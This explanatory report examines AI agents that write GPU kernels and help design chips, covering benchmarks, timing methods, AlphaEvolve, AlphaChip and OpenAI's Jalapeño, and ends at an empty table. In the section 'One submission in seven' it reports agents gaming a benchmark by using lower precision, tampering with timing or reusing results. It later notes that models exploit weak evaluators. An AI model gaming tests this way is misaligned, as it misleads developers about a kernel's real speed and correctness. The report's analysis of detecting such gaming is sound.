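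| Bound | Baseline | New kernel | Speedup | SOL Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 100 µs | 150 µs | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50 µs | 100 µs | 100 µs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 µs | 100 µs | 60 µs | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 µs | 100 µs | 60 µs | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| 50 µs | 100 µs | 50 µs | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The third and fourth rows have the same speedup, but the kernel in the fourth row is six times slower than the hardware allows. Such cases are common. Among Nvidia's own results, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to the hardware's limit, and some kernels that were ten times as fast as PyTorch still took more than ten times the minimum time.

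Nvidia's agents reached a median score of 0.732, with the PyTorch programs as the baseline. A kernel with this score closes 63% of the gap between PyTorch's running time and the bound. The score's formula explains the 0.98 correlation between the score and the share of the gap closed, which Lin and colleagues cite in support of the score. With PyTorch as the baseline, the score is exactly 1 / (2 − share), so the correlation would be high whatever the kernels did.

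The score also depends on a baseline that changes. Nvidia made its agents' best solutions, which it has not published, the new baseline and plans to replace them as better ones appear. A kernel that scored 0.732 and then became the baseline would now score 0.5. Only the upper end of the scale stays fixed, so scores from different releases are not comparable.

On November 11, Amazon's system led the three public boards it had entered, with scores measured against the harder baseline. It ran over a thousand agents at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. Qu and colleagues also give the speedup that a perfect kernel would have on each board, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

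| Tasks | Mean SOL Score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the bound | Running time relative to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Sequences | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
| 8-bit and 4-bit | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 |

The kernels with the highest score are the furthest from the hardware's limit. Their baseline is so slow that they can close most of the gap between it and the limit and still take four times the minimum possible time. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that a kernel runs at 91% of the hardware's maximum speed.

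The leading system ranked first on 89 of the 209 tasks on these boards. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that on one matrix task, a single agent got stuck at a score of 0.441, while a group of agents reached 0.546. Amazon's kernel for what appears to be the same task was 4% slower than the baseline.

### Timing a kernel fairly

Unlike the bound, which is calculated, a kernel's running time has to be measured, and small differences in how it is measured can change the ranking. SOL-ExecBench's test harness closely controls the measurement conditions.

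| Measure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| GPU clock fixed at 1,500 MHz | The same kernel gets different times as the GPU heats up and changes speed |
| Cache cleared before every timed run | A kernel finds its inputs in fast memory because the last run left them there |
| 10 untimed runs first | One-time setup counts as running time |
| Three trials of 50 timed runs | Random variation decides between kernels of similar speed |
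| New copies of the inputs for each run | Results left over from one run affect the next |
| One kernel at a time on each GPU | Several programs compete for the same hardware |
| A separate process for each submission | One faulty submission affects those after it |
| Static checks of the code by a language model | A submission breaks rules in ways that its output does not reveal |

The harness also runs each kernel on several sets of random inputs. Nvidia set the permitted error for 16-bit and 32-bit tasks by running the PyTorch program repeatedly, measuring how much its results varied, and adding a 25% margin.

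Amazon's GPUs ran at up to 1,965 MHz, 31% above the benchmark's clock rate, but the kernels gained only about 19% in speed. Kernels limited by memory speed gain little from a faster processor, so a higher clock also changes which kernels look best.

These conditions make results comparable but differ from normal use. In a running model, one kernel has often just written the data the next one needs, so some of it is still in the cache. A GPU under heavy load may also lower its clock to stay within its power limit. A kernel that uses less power can then run faster than one that uses more, an advantage that may not appear at a fixed 1,500 MHz.

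### One submission in seven

Nvidia's checks flagged 589 of its agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the test. The most common method, used in 259 cases, was to compute in lower precision than the task required. The other flagged submissions interfered with the measurement or reused earlier results instead of computing them again.

The 14.5% rate of gamed submissions matters more than it may seem to, because developers keep only the fastest kernel for each task. Nvidia's figures imply roughly 4,060 submissions, or about 17 per task. If the gamed ones were spread randomly across tasks, 93% of tasks would have at least one, and it would often be the fastest candidate. They probably cluster on certain tasks, but a team that kept the fastest kernel that passed an ordinary test would still end up with a much larger share of gamed kernels than 14.5%.

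The figure covers only what the checks caught. Some gamed kernels may have passed, and the language model that reviewed the code may have rejected some legitimate ones. For this reason, people review every kernel Nvidia considers as a new baseline.

### When lower precision is fair

Lower precision is the hardest category to judge because engineers routinely use it deliberately. SOL-ExecBench allows it if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the result stays within a tight tolerance. Whether it counts as an optimization or a violation therefore depends on the tolerance, which is checked only on the test inputs.

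The 16-bit format FP16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that squares its inputs in FP16 overflows when they exceed about 256. If all the test inputs are below 100, the kernel passes and may be much faster than a 32-bit version, but it fails in a model that produces inputs of 300.

Amazon's agents produced two kernels with numerical problems. One was correct for every input size but overflowed in FP16 when the team tried extreme values. Replacing it with a safer version reduced the speedup on that task from 1.62 to 0.48. The other computed gradients for an image model 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed all the official tests, but it failed on some other input sizes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the sums. Making it accurate enough reduced the speedup to 4.17. The agents eventually reached 15.2 by building on the corrected version, so the original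 kernel had not been close to the hardware's limit.

A precision shortcut is legitimate if the user knows about it and the error stays acceptable on the data the kernel will receive. As with TF32, the speedup can be credited to better code only if the baseline can also use the same format. If a task requires 32-bit accuracy, an undisclosed shortcut that delivers less is cheating even if the kernel passes the test.

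### From one kernel to a whole model

Even an honest speedup may hardly matter to someone using the model. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the total running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5% of a program's running time makes the program 2.6% faster. This calculation assumes that the rest of the program takes as long as before, which was not the case when the AMD kernel became faster but total GPU time went up.

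In *KForge*, Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a B200 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. KForge is an agent system from the start-up Gimlet Labs that runs on Claude Opus 4.6. One agent writes kernels, and another reads the profiler's output and suggests improvements. The baseline was TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, and the agents rewrote three of its kernels. The table gives the kernels' times at batch size 8, the size the team also used to test the whole model.

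| Kernel | TensorRT-LLM | KForge | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and RMSNorm | 2.86 µs | 2.54 µs | 1.13 |
| Combining the outputs of the model's experts | 2.18 µs | 2.02 µs | 1.08 |
| Adding position information and updating the KV cache | 3.10 µs | 3.12 µs | 0.99 |

Installing all three kernels raised the model's throughput by 2.12%, from 2,602 to 2,657 tokens a second. The gain is small but real, since results varied by less than 0.1% over seven runs.

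The kernel times alone explain only part of the measured speedup. If the first kernel runs twice in each of the model's 24 layers and the others run once, the new kernels should save about 19 microseconds per generation step. A step takes about 3.1 milliseconds, so throughput should rise by only 0.6%. The measured saving was about 64 microseconds per step. Perhaps the new kernels also shorten the gaps between neighboring operations, or run faster with real data than when timed alone. Timing a kernel alone can therefore underestimate its value as well as overestimate it.

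To get stable results, the team fixed the clock at 1,500 MHz and switched off TensorRT-LLM's autotuner, which tries several kernels and picks the fastest. This was fair to both sides, but a customer would normally leave the autotuner on, which might change the gain.

### CAKE: helping the agent find its mistakes

Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University tried to improve the agent's tools instead of its instructions. An agent that writes CUDA directly may learn only that its kernel hangs, not which of hundreds of lines caused it. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate representation in which the agent states which groups of threads load data, which ones multiply, and when each has to wait for the others. A compiler checks this plan for errors, points to the faulty part, and translates a valid plan into CUDA.

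The main test ran a step of k-means, a method for sorting data into clusters, at one input size on a B200. GPT-5.6 Sol had three attempts with CAKE and three writing CUDA and PTX directly, each limited to 80 million tokens. The baseline was a tuned Triton kernel that took 0.938 milliseconds.

| Method | Median speedup | Range over three runs | Median working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | 1.144 | 1.041 to 1.205 | 1.89 hours |
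| Direct CUDA and PTX | 0.928 | 0.852 to 1.151 | 3.73 hours |

CAKE probably helped, but each method had only three runs, and the best direct run slightly beat CAKE's median. A larger budget might have narrowed the gap, because all three direct runs were still improving when the budget ran out, while the CAKE runs had stopped improving.

The step needs about 550 billion operations. A B200 can sustain roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second, so the roofline minimum is about 0.27 milliseconds. CAKE's median kernel took 0.82 milliseconds, so it ran at about a third of the chip's sustainable speed even though it beat a tuned baseline. Its SOL Score would be about 0.55, compared with 0.47 for direct CUDA.

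CAKE's results in serving systems are mixed. Its agents reduced the running time of a small matrix multiplication kernel by 18 to 23%. Throughput rose by up to 7.6% in a test with gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU, but the difference was within the noise when the model was split across four GPUs. The new kernel changed no tokens in the team's comparison of gpt-oss outputs, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy, at least in this case.

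### Kernels that pass their tests and harm the model

Other kernels do change a model's answers. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks drawn from code changes that the developers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang (another program for running language models) had accepted. The model has to speed up an existing Triton kernel in 13 tasks, fix or extend one in 7, and write a new one in 11. The researchers install each kernel in the original software and run its unit tests. Where possible, they also measure a complete AI model's accuracy, the time until its first token, and the time for each later token.

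One study tested five model configurations released between December 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on RTX 3090 graphics cards. To succeed, an attempt had to pass all unit tests without reducing accuracy or making either measured time more than about 2% worse. On average, 43% of attempts passed the unit tests, but only 19% succeeded. Success rates were 31% for fixes and extensions, 23% for optimizations and 5% for new kernels.

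One failure came from two rounding differences. The kernel split a long sum among groups of threads, which added their partial results in whatever order they finished. It also rounded the partial results to a different format than the original. Each error was small enough to pass the unit tests. But the model used the kernel in dozens of layers for each of thousands of tokens, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. A stricter unit test would not easily solve this, because the acceptable error depends on the model and the length of its answers.

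Among kernels that passed the unit tests, only 48% preserved the model's accuracy. Some of the other 52% may have failed by chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and harmless rounding changes can turn a few right answers into wrong ones or the reverse. If the accuracy rule allows no margin for this, a harmless kernel will fail nearly half the time. Running the original kernel repeatedly with different orders of addition would show how much the score varies from rounding alone.

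The kernels hardly improved speed. The average speedup was 1.058 for the time to the first token and 0.961, a slight slowdown, for the time per later token. The first-token gain depends on GPT-5.4, whose average of 1.375 comes from only a few working kernels. The other four configurations averaged 0.98. However, the baseline was code that experienced developers had reviewed and accepted, so a ratio near 1 means that the model roughly matched the experts, which is much more impressive than matching ordinary PyTorch.

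### How the baseline sets the headline

KForge improved throughput by 2.12% on Nvidia's B200 but achieved an average 5.13x speedup on Intel's Arc B580, a consumer graphics card. The Intel test measured 37 individual KernelBench tasks, not a complete model. Each task combines a matrix multiplication with several simpler steps. The baseline was the faster of PyTorch's ordinary mode and torch.compile.

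Sereda and colleagues attribute the Intel speedup mainly to combining operations and to 16-bit arithmetic. The times they list suggest that most of it came from the 16-bit arithmetic. In KernelBench's current version, three of the four listed tasks involve a multiplication with about 137 billion operations. The B580 can do roughly 13.7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the multiplication alone takes about 10 milliseconds at that precision. The baselines took 9.9 to 10 milliseconds to complete each entire task.

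The baselines were therefore already close to the card's 32-bit limit, and combining the steps could save little time. KForge's kernels took 1.5 to 1.8 milliseconds because they multiplied in FP16 on the card's matrix units, Intel's counterpart to Tensor Cores. This is useful for anyone who can accept FP16, but most of the speedup would probably have disappeared against a PyTorch baseline that also used FP16.

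A reported speedup can also depend on what is timed. CAKE's agents rewrote a kernel that combines several steps of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For one input size, the new version was 6.2 times as fast as a kernel from the FlashInfer library when the team timed the whole call, but only 1.2 times as fast in GPU time. The new version starts two operations on the GPU instead of five, so most of the 6.2-fold speedup comes from shorter gaps between operations. Serving software can often shorten these gaps by recording a sequence of operations and replaying it, and users would then see a speedup closer to 1.2-fold.

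A baseline may also have been tuned for different hardware. CAKE's agents wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention that was on average 2.05 times as fast as Moonshot's FlashKDA on a B200. Moonshot timed FlashKDA on the older H20, so FlashKDA may not have been tuned for the B200. Ye and colleagues confirmed that the new kernel works when Kimi K3 is running, but did not report how much it sped K3 up.

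Contests reduce some of these problems because the organizers choose the baseline and do the timing. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* a 1.71x speedup over FlashInfer for a mixture-of-experts kernel on a B200, measured in the official evaluation of a contest at the MLSys conference. The top entry in the contest's agent-assisted track reached 1.68x. Both results are more impressive than KForge's much larger speedup of 5.13x because engineers had already optimized the FlashInfer library for serving.

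Qu and colleagues at Amazon have not yet measured their kernels in a serving system. They plan to do so for models with matching input sizes, and they expect smaller gains than on single kernels because serving software already uses tuned libraries.

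## Use inside companies, and how far the loop is closed

Amazon has not yet measured how much its kernels improve a running system. Google published such a measurement in May 2025, when it announced AlphaEvolve, an agent in which language models rewrite a program and automatic tests score the results. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

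Moonshot, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also report that AI helps them write kernels or design chips. These reports deserve more weight than a showcase in one respect, because a company that trains a model with a faulty kernel suffers the consequences itself. But each company chooses which successes to publish.

### What a faster kernel is worth

A person has to set up AlphaEvolve for each problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what the person supplies: instructions from an expert, a first version of the code, and a program, called the evaluator, that scores each candidate. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator compiles and scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database used to build the next round of prompts. The database also keeps programs that differ from the top scorer in length or complexity, so the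 search is less likely to get stuck on variations of one early success.

For the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into tiles. The task suits this method well because correct candidates can be ranked by running time alone. The 23% average speedup was measured against rules that Google's own experts wrote, which is a respectable baseline.

The formula for a whole program's speedup, rewritten to give the time saved, shows how much of the training run the kernel occupied:

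saving = share of running time × (1 − 1 / speedup)

A speedup of 1.23 cuts the kernel's running time by 18.7%. If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel took about 5.3% of training time. A DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which could instead mean that the kernel needs 23% less time. The speedup would then be 1.30 and the kernel's share of training time 4.3%. Since Google rounds the saving to 1%, the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

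By the same formula, if this kernel took 5.3% of training time, even a version that took no time would shorten training by only 5.3%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many more parts of the program. Making everything 23% faster would save 18.7% of training time.

Code that has had little tuning leaves more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the first announcement, reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This cuts training time by 50%, compared with 1% for Gemini, probably because Klarna's code was less efficient to begin with.

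AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's computers. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, a small share but a valuable saving across so many machines. The kernel would save as much only if Gemini's training used 70% of those resources. Google had already been using the scheduling rule for over a year when it announced the result, and the rule is short enough for engineers to read and correct.

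### Circuits for Google's TPUs

In 2025, AlphaEvolve also produced a Verilog rewrite for the TPU, Google's own accelerator. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and the TPU's designers verified it before putting it into an upcoming chip.

A circuit can contain unnecessary bits. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers fits in 16 bits, and the sum of 256 such products fits in 24. If the circuit carries the sum in 32 bits, the top eight are always zero, and a designer can delete them without changing any result. An equivalence check can prove that the smaller circuit gives the same answers, so nobody has to trust the model that suggested the change.

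The rewrite probably had little effect on the finished chip, because the synthesis tools independently caught the same redundancy, according to Google's white paper on AlphaEvolve. The case shows that a language model can make a correct change to a production circuit that experts had already optimized, but not that the change made the TPU smaller.

The 2026 update describes AlphaEvolve as "a regular tool" for optimizing the next generation of TPUs, and it quotes Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. Dean presumably means a different circuit from the one with unused bits deleted, since that change is hardly counterintuitive. Google gives no area, power or speed figures for it. The update also says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache should keep, while similar work had previously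 taken people months.

Other companies can now try the agent, which Google Cloud has offered to all customers since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

### AlphaChip and its disputed comparison

Google's use of AI in chip layout is older than AlphaEvolve and much more controversial. Its AlphaChip system decides where to put a chip block's macros, which are large ready-made components, mostly memories. It places them one at a time on a grid, and other software then fills in the small logic cells. AlphaChip then receives a reward based on estimates of wire length and crowding. It learns from many such attempts, first on older blocks and then on the new one.

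Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts in power, speed and area. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* credits AlphaChip with a part in four generations of the TPU. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, which Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, but Google has also said that it uses AlphaChip's layouts in its chips.

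Other researchers could not reproduce the advantage. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. It generally did worse than a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes, keeps those that help and occasionally accepts one that doesn't. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for the software maker Synopsys, argued that the *Nature* paper lacked the data needed to check its claims and used weak baselines.

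Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in November 2024 that the San Diego team had not run the same method. They said the team had skipped the pre-training on older blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training before it converged. The objection about pre-training is serious because learning from earlier chips is the paper's main idea. A system that starts from scratch on each block has no obvious reason to beat simulated annealing.

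But no one can use the reply to check the original result. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, compared it with human layouts of TPU blocks, and keeps those blocks secret, so the comparison still depends on Google's account. Google did release pre-trained weights in 2024, which makes a fairer test on public designs possible. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and investigated. In September 2024 it let the paper stand, removed the warning and published an addendum by the researchers.

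Both sides may be right about what they observed. Google can run AlphaChip on every block, keep the layouts its engineers like and use another method for the rest. The chips would work, and AlphaChip would have been useful in designing them, even if simulated annealing with the same computing budget would have done as well. AlphaChip's use in four generations of TPU is good evidence that its layouts were fit to manufacture, but little evidence of how they compare with the best alternative, because Google did not manufacture the alternative.

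### Nvidia's cells and adders

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* summarizes a conversation at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, in which the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described its methods to Dean. The largest saving in labor comes from NVCell, which draws the layouts of standard cells. Nvidia needs 2,500 to 3,000 of these cells each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. The work used to take eight engineers about 10 months, and NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU.

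A genetic algorithm proposes layouts, many of which break the manufacturer's rules, for instance by placing two wires too close together. A second program then moves the wires to fix these violations. It was trained by trial and error, with a reward for each violation it cleared and a small penalty for each step. The finished cells match or beat human-designed ones in size, power and speed.

Eighty months of engineering for 2,750 cells is a little over half a working day per cell, so each cell is a small problem. A rule checker can also test each result immediately. The small size, many repetitions and automatic checking probably explain why Nvidia could automate the task completely with NVCell, which it first presented in 2021, years before language models could write a useful kernel.

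PrefixRL, from 2022, designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. In an adder, the highest bit of the sum can depend on a carry that starts at the lowest bit. Passing the carry along one bit at a time needs little hardware but takes 64 steps in a 64-bit adder. Working out the carries for groups of bits in parallel takes about six steps but needs more gates. Many designs fall between these two, and PrefixRL found a 64-bit adder that meets its timing target in 25% less area than one from standard commercial tools. Dally called PrefixRL's designs "bizarre". If, for illustration, adders occupied 4% of a chip, using such adders throughout would free 1% of the chip's area.

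Neither system is a language model. Nvidia uses its language models for chip design, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, for more modest tasks: answering engineers' questions, writing short pieces of code and summarizing bug reports. It built them by further training Llama 2, an open model, on its internal documents, including the hardware code of every GPU it has made. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023, their performance is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do with the same documents. Verification is still the longest stage, and Dally considers designing a whole GPU from a prompt a distant goal.

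### Kernels for chips that few people can program

There is plenty of public code for Nvidia GPUs but hardly any for a company's private accelerator. Stanford's experiments on AMD cards suggested that a shortage of examples limits how well models perform. Meta and OpenAI have both found ways to work around this shortage.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's agent of the same name as a search that adds relevant documentation to the model's prompts and keeps a permanent store of what it has learned about each chip. The agent produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operators on each of three kinds of hardware, including Meta's own accelerator, for a total of 480 combinations. Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads and says that work that used to take weeks now takes hours.

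KernelEvolve's pass rate of 480 out of 480 is higher than any model achieved on a single attempt at KernelBench, but KernelEvolve can keep trying until a kernel passes. Its pass rate therefore shows that the search eventually succeeds on every operator tested, not how often a single attempt works.

Meta's saving is hard to work out from the range of speedups because it also depends on how much of a program's time each kernel takes. A kernel that takes 1% of the time and becomes 17 times as fast saves 0.94% of it, while one that takes 20% and becomes only 1.25 times as fast saves 4%. Meta's infrastructure makes hundreds of trillions of predictions a day, so either saving would probably be worth far more than the search cost.

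OpenAI's case is more extreme because its new accelerator, Jalapeño, had almost no software when it came back from the factory in 2026. The chip runs trained models to generate text. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that its engineers, working with its coding agent Codex, got three open models running fast on the chip within two months. For selected parts of one model, gpt-oss, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those that OpenAI's experts had written.

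These speedups cut the time those parts take by 33 to 44%. If those parts made up half of the model's running time, it would generate text 20 to 29% faster. OpenAI does not say what share of the running time they make up, and notes that the figures do not apply to the whole model.

The expert kernels used as the baseline were also new. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that throughput at some settings more than doubled in under two weeks. Much of the software must have been far from the hardware's limit to improve that quickly, so a speedup of 1.8 is less remarkable than it would be over a mature library like cuBLAS. The speed of development is the stronger result. OpenAI had no kernels for MLA, DeepSeek's attention method, until it decided to run a DeepSeek model as a benchmark, and Codex wrote them without help from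 the kernel team.

People who reposted the SemiAnalysis article added that OpenAI's engineers could not follow the AI-written code. That statement does not appear in the article's free portion, where SemiAnalysis reports only that the kernel team did not intervene. The code is hard to read. Some kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and Shan and colleagues compare the style to assembly language. OpenAI's engineers still worked closely with the model on their early kernels.

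When nobody reads a kernel line by line, confidence in its correctness depends on tests. OpenAI uses correctness checks and its own sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program for errors such as reading the wrong memory. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that the models' GSM8K scores are about as good as on Nvidia chips. This kind of check exposed harmful kernels in RealisticTritonBench, so it is more reassuring than comparing outputs alone. Rarer faults, such as one that appears only in very long conversations, could still go undetected.

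### Nine months, or sixteen

Jalapeño is the most advanced manufactured chip whose developer has described AI's part in the design. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that AI helped explore designs, shorten verification and shrink the arithmetic circuits.

The nine-month figure leaves out much of the work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from OpenAI's conference talk, starts the count at the first RTL and dates the architecture to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Sequoia puts the usual time for chips of this class at 18 to 36 months. Measured from the first hires, OpenAI was only slightly faster than the 18-month minimum, though it also had to build a team in that time.

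In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributes the speed to close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise in turning a design into silicon, and its own models, but does not say how many months each factor saved.

Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes OpenAI's president as saying that the models greatly reduced the area of components that people had already optimized. He doubted that any of the improvements were beyond human designers. Experts who looked at them would say that the idea was already on their list, behind about 20 others that would have taken another month. On that account, AI either saved about a month of circuit optimization or gave OpenAI a better chip on the same date. Help with verification may have saved more time.

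Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix engines by 10% and that of its vector units by 8%, but they note that OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and transistor speed used in its comparison. If the matrix engines cover 30% of the chip, shrinking them by 10% frees 3% of its area. OpenAI could use that space for more arithmetic units, which would speed up reading prompts. The extra units would help much less with writing answers, because memory bandwidth usually limits that step.

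Jalapeño's overall performance is even weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. OpenAI compared it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 by dividing the tokens each chip processed per second by its rated power. Multiplying the result by a chip's rated power gives that chip's speed.

| Model | Jalapeño compared with | Advantage per kilowatt | Speed per chip relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GB200 | 1.90 | 1.11 |
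| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.53 | 0.77 |

At peak throughput, Jalapeño is slower than a GB300 but draws half the power. Shan and colleagues consider this an advantage for OpenAI, because its growth is limited more by electricity than by money. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but otherwise rely on the company's numbers. They think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, because both use the new generation of memory, HBM4.

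Newer memory, a newer manufacturing process and a simpler network on the chip could each explain part of Jalapeño's lead over the older Nvidia chips, and people made those choices. To measure AI's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare Jalapeño with the same chip built from its engineers' original circuits. Nobody would pay to manufacture that version, but OpenAI could simulate it.

### From a faster kernel to the next model

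If AI improves the hardware and software used for AI, the next AI should be better at improving them, and the cycle could repeat. The fast version of this loop involves kernels. A model writes a faster kernel, which makes training cheaper. The developer then trains a better model for the same money, and that model writes even faster kernels.

Moonshot AI has described the tightest such loop, in which an early version of Kimi K3 took over most of the team's kernel optimization while K3 was still in development. It is unclear whether "most" refers to the number of kernels, the working hours or the speed gained. The timing also limits how much K3 itself could benefit. If the new kernels arrived with a fifth of the training left and made each step 5% shorter, they would have shortened the whole run by 1%. Any kernels that can be reused for the next model or for serving customers would bring a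 larger benefit.

Google's 1% is the only published measurement that covers both of the loop's first two steps, from the AI-written change to the length of a training run. The third step has no published measurement, but a rough estimate is possible. In a well-known scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a language model's loss falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. With 1% more computing, the loss would be

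1.01^(−0.05) ≈ 0.9995

times as large, or 0.05% lower. Doubling the computing would lower it by 3.4%. A model with a loss 0.05% lower would hardly write noticeably better kernels, so the loop would add almost nothing in its second round.

The loop would speed up by itself only if each round's gain led to at least as large a gain in the next round. The known gains are far too small for that. Unlike most other software, kernels also have a hard speed limit, the roofline, set by the chip's peak compute and memory bandwidth. Models have become much better at writing kernels (in Nvidia's tests, GPT-5.2's kernels averaged more than twice the speed of GPT-5's), but OpenAI did not achieve that improvement by saving 1% on training.

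However, the estimate leaves out two effects that could be larger. One is the time engineers save. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, and Meta reports a similar change. A team that no longer waits weeks for a fast kernel can test more ideas, and some of those ideas will improve the model by much more than 1%.

New model designs also need new kernels. Moonshot estimates that the changes in K3's architecture and training make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor in turning computing power into capability. Two of those changes, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, had few or no fast kernels when Moonshot adopted them. An architecture that needs 20% less arithmetic saves no time if its kernels run at half the speed of the old ones. Agents that can quickly write good kernels for an unusual design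 therefore make more designs worth trying. Moonshot does not say how much of the efficiency gain depended on K3's own kernels, and its researchers still chose the architecture.

People remain part of this loop even where AI writes the kernels automatically. They decide which kernels matter, write or approve the evaluator, and choose how to use the computing time saved. Writing or approving the evaluator is probably the most important of these tasks, because models readily exploit a weak one.

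### The slower loop through chips

The loop through chips offers larger gains per round, but each round takes years instead of days. A chip that does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt matters far more than a 1% saving on training, though only an unknown part of that improvement comes from AI. AI models finished their work on Jalapeño's circuits before November 2025. OpenAI planned to install the first systems by the end of 2026, though Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number. According to Shan and colleagues, most production is due at the end of 2027. By then, the models that helped with the design will be more than two years old.

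Correcting the chip also takes months. The tests in August used the first version of the silicon, and a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already at the factory. But OpenAI had a simulator that predicts the real chip's speed to within 5%, so engineers and agents can estimate a kernel's speed without waiting for hardware.

OpenAI calls its version of the loop a flywheel. In the June announcement, better infrastructure leads to more capable models, then to better products, more customers and more revenue, which pays for the next infrastructure. Several of these links are commercial, so the loop would stop if customers stopped paying, even if the models had become very good at designing circuits.

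The project also began with a human decision. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says it started when Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, concluded that infrastructure would set AI companies apart and looked for ways to make computing cheaper. People then hired the team, chose the architecture and signed the contracts. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip, TSMC makes it, and Celestica helps build the boards and racks.

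Money is another constraint. Sequoia estimates that designing a chip for a 3-nanometer process, the generation Jalapeño uses, costs $600 million to $650 million, and that human labor accounts for 50 to 70% of this. By the same saving formula, if AI did half of the human work for free, the project would cost 25 to 35% less, but still about $400 million or more. Sequoia has a financial interest in the view that AI can transform chip design, but even on its figures, somebody has to approve a very large budget.

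The link from Jalapeño back to training is indirect. OpenAI built the chip to run models and will keep using Nvidia's hardware for both training and running them. Jalapeño could free some of that hardware for training, and it could generate the long practice answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning. In June, engineering samples were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of OpenAI's coding models, so a model that writes code has run on a chip that such models helped to design. As with Qwen on Redwood, the model gives essentially the same answers on Jalapeño as on other hardware, only faster or more cheaply.

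OpenAI's second-generation chip was "deep in development" in August, before the first had entered service. The models that had worked on the second chip by then were therefore trained and served on other companies' chips.

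## What outsiders can rerun, and what they have repeated

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the organizations that built them. Outsiders can test it in three ways. They can check the finished product, for example by running MiniTriton on their own GPU. They can give the same model the same task and see what it builds. Or they can repeat the task many times and count how often the model succeeds.

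Checking a compiler requires only its code and a suitable GPU. Repeating the work that produced it also requires the prompts, the agent framework, the model and the design tools. Even then, the second result will differ from the first, because language models generate text partly at random. Moonshot AI ran K3's benchmarks at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the model samples each token from the probabilities it has calculated. At that setting, two 48-hour runs from the same prompt would soon diverge and probably produce two different chips. The repeat would still succeed if the second chip met the same requirements.

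### What each project has released

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the published accounts neither confirm a release nor rule one out.

| Project | Code or RTL | Prompts | Agent framework | Model | Open tools | Raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
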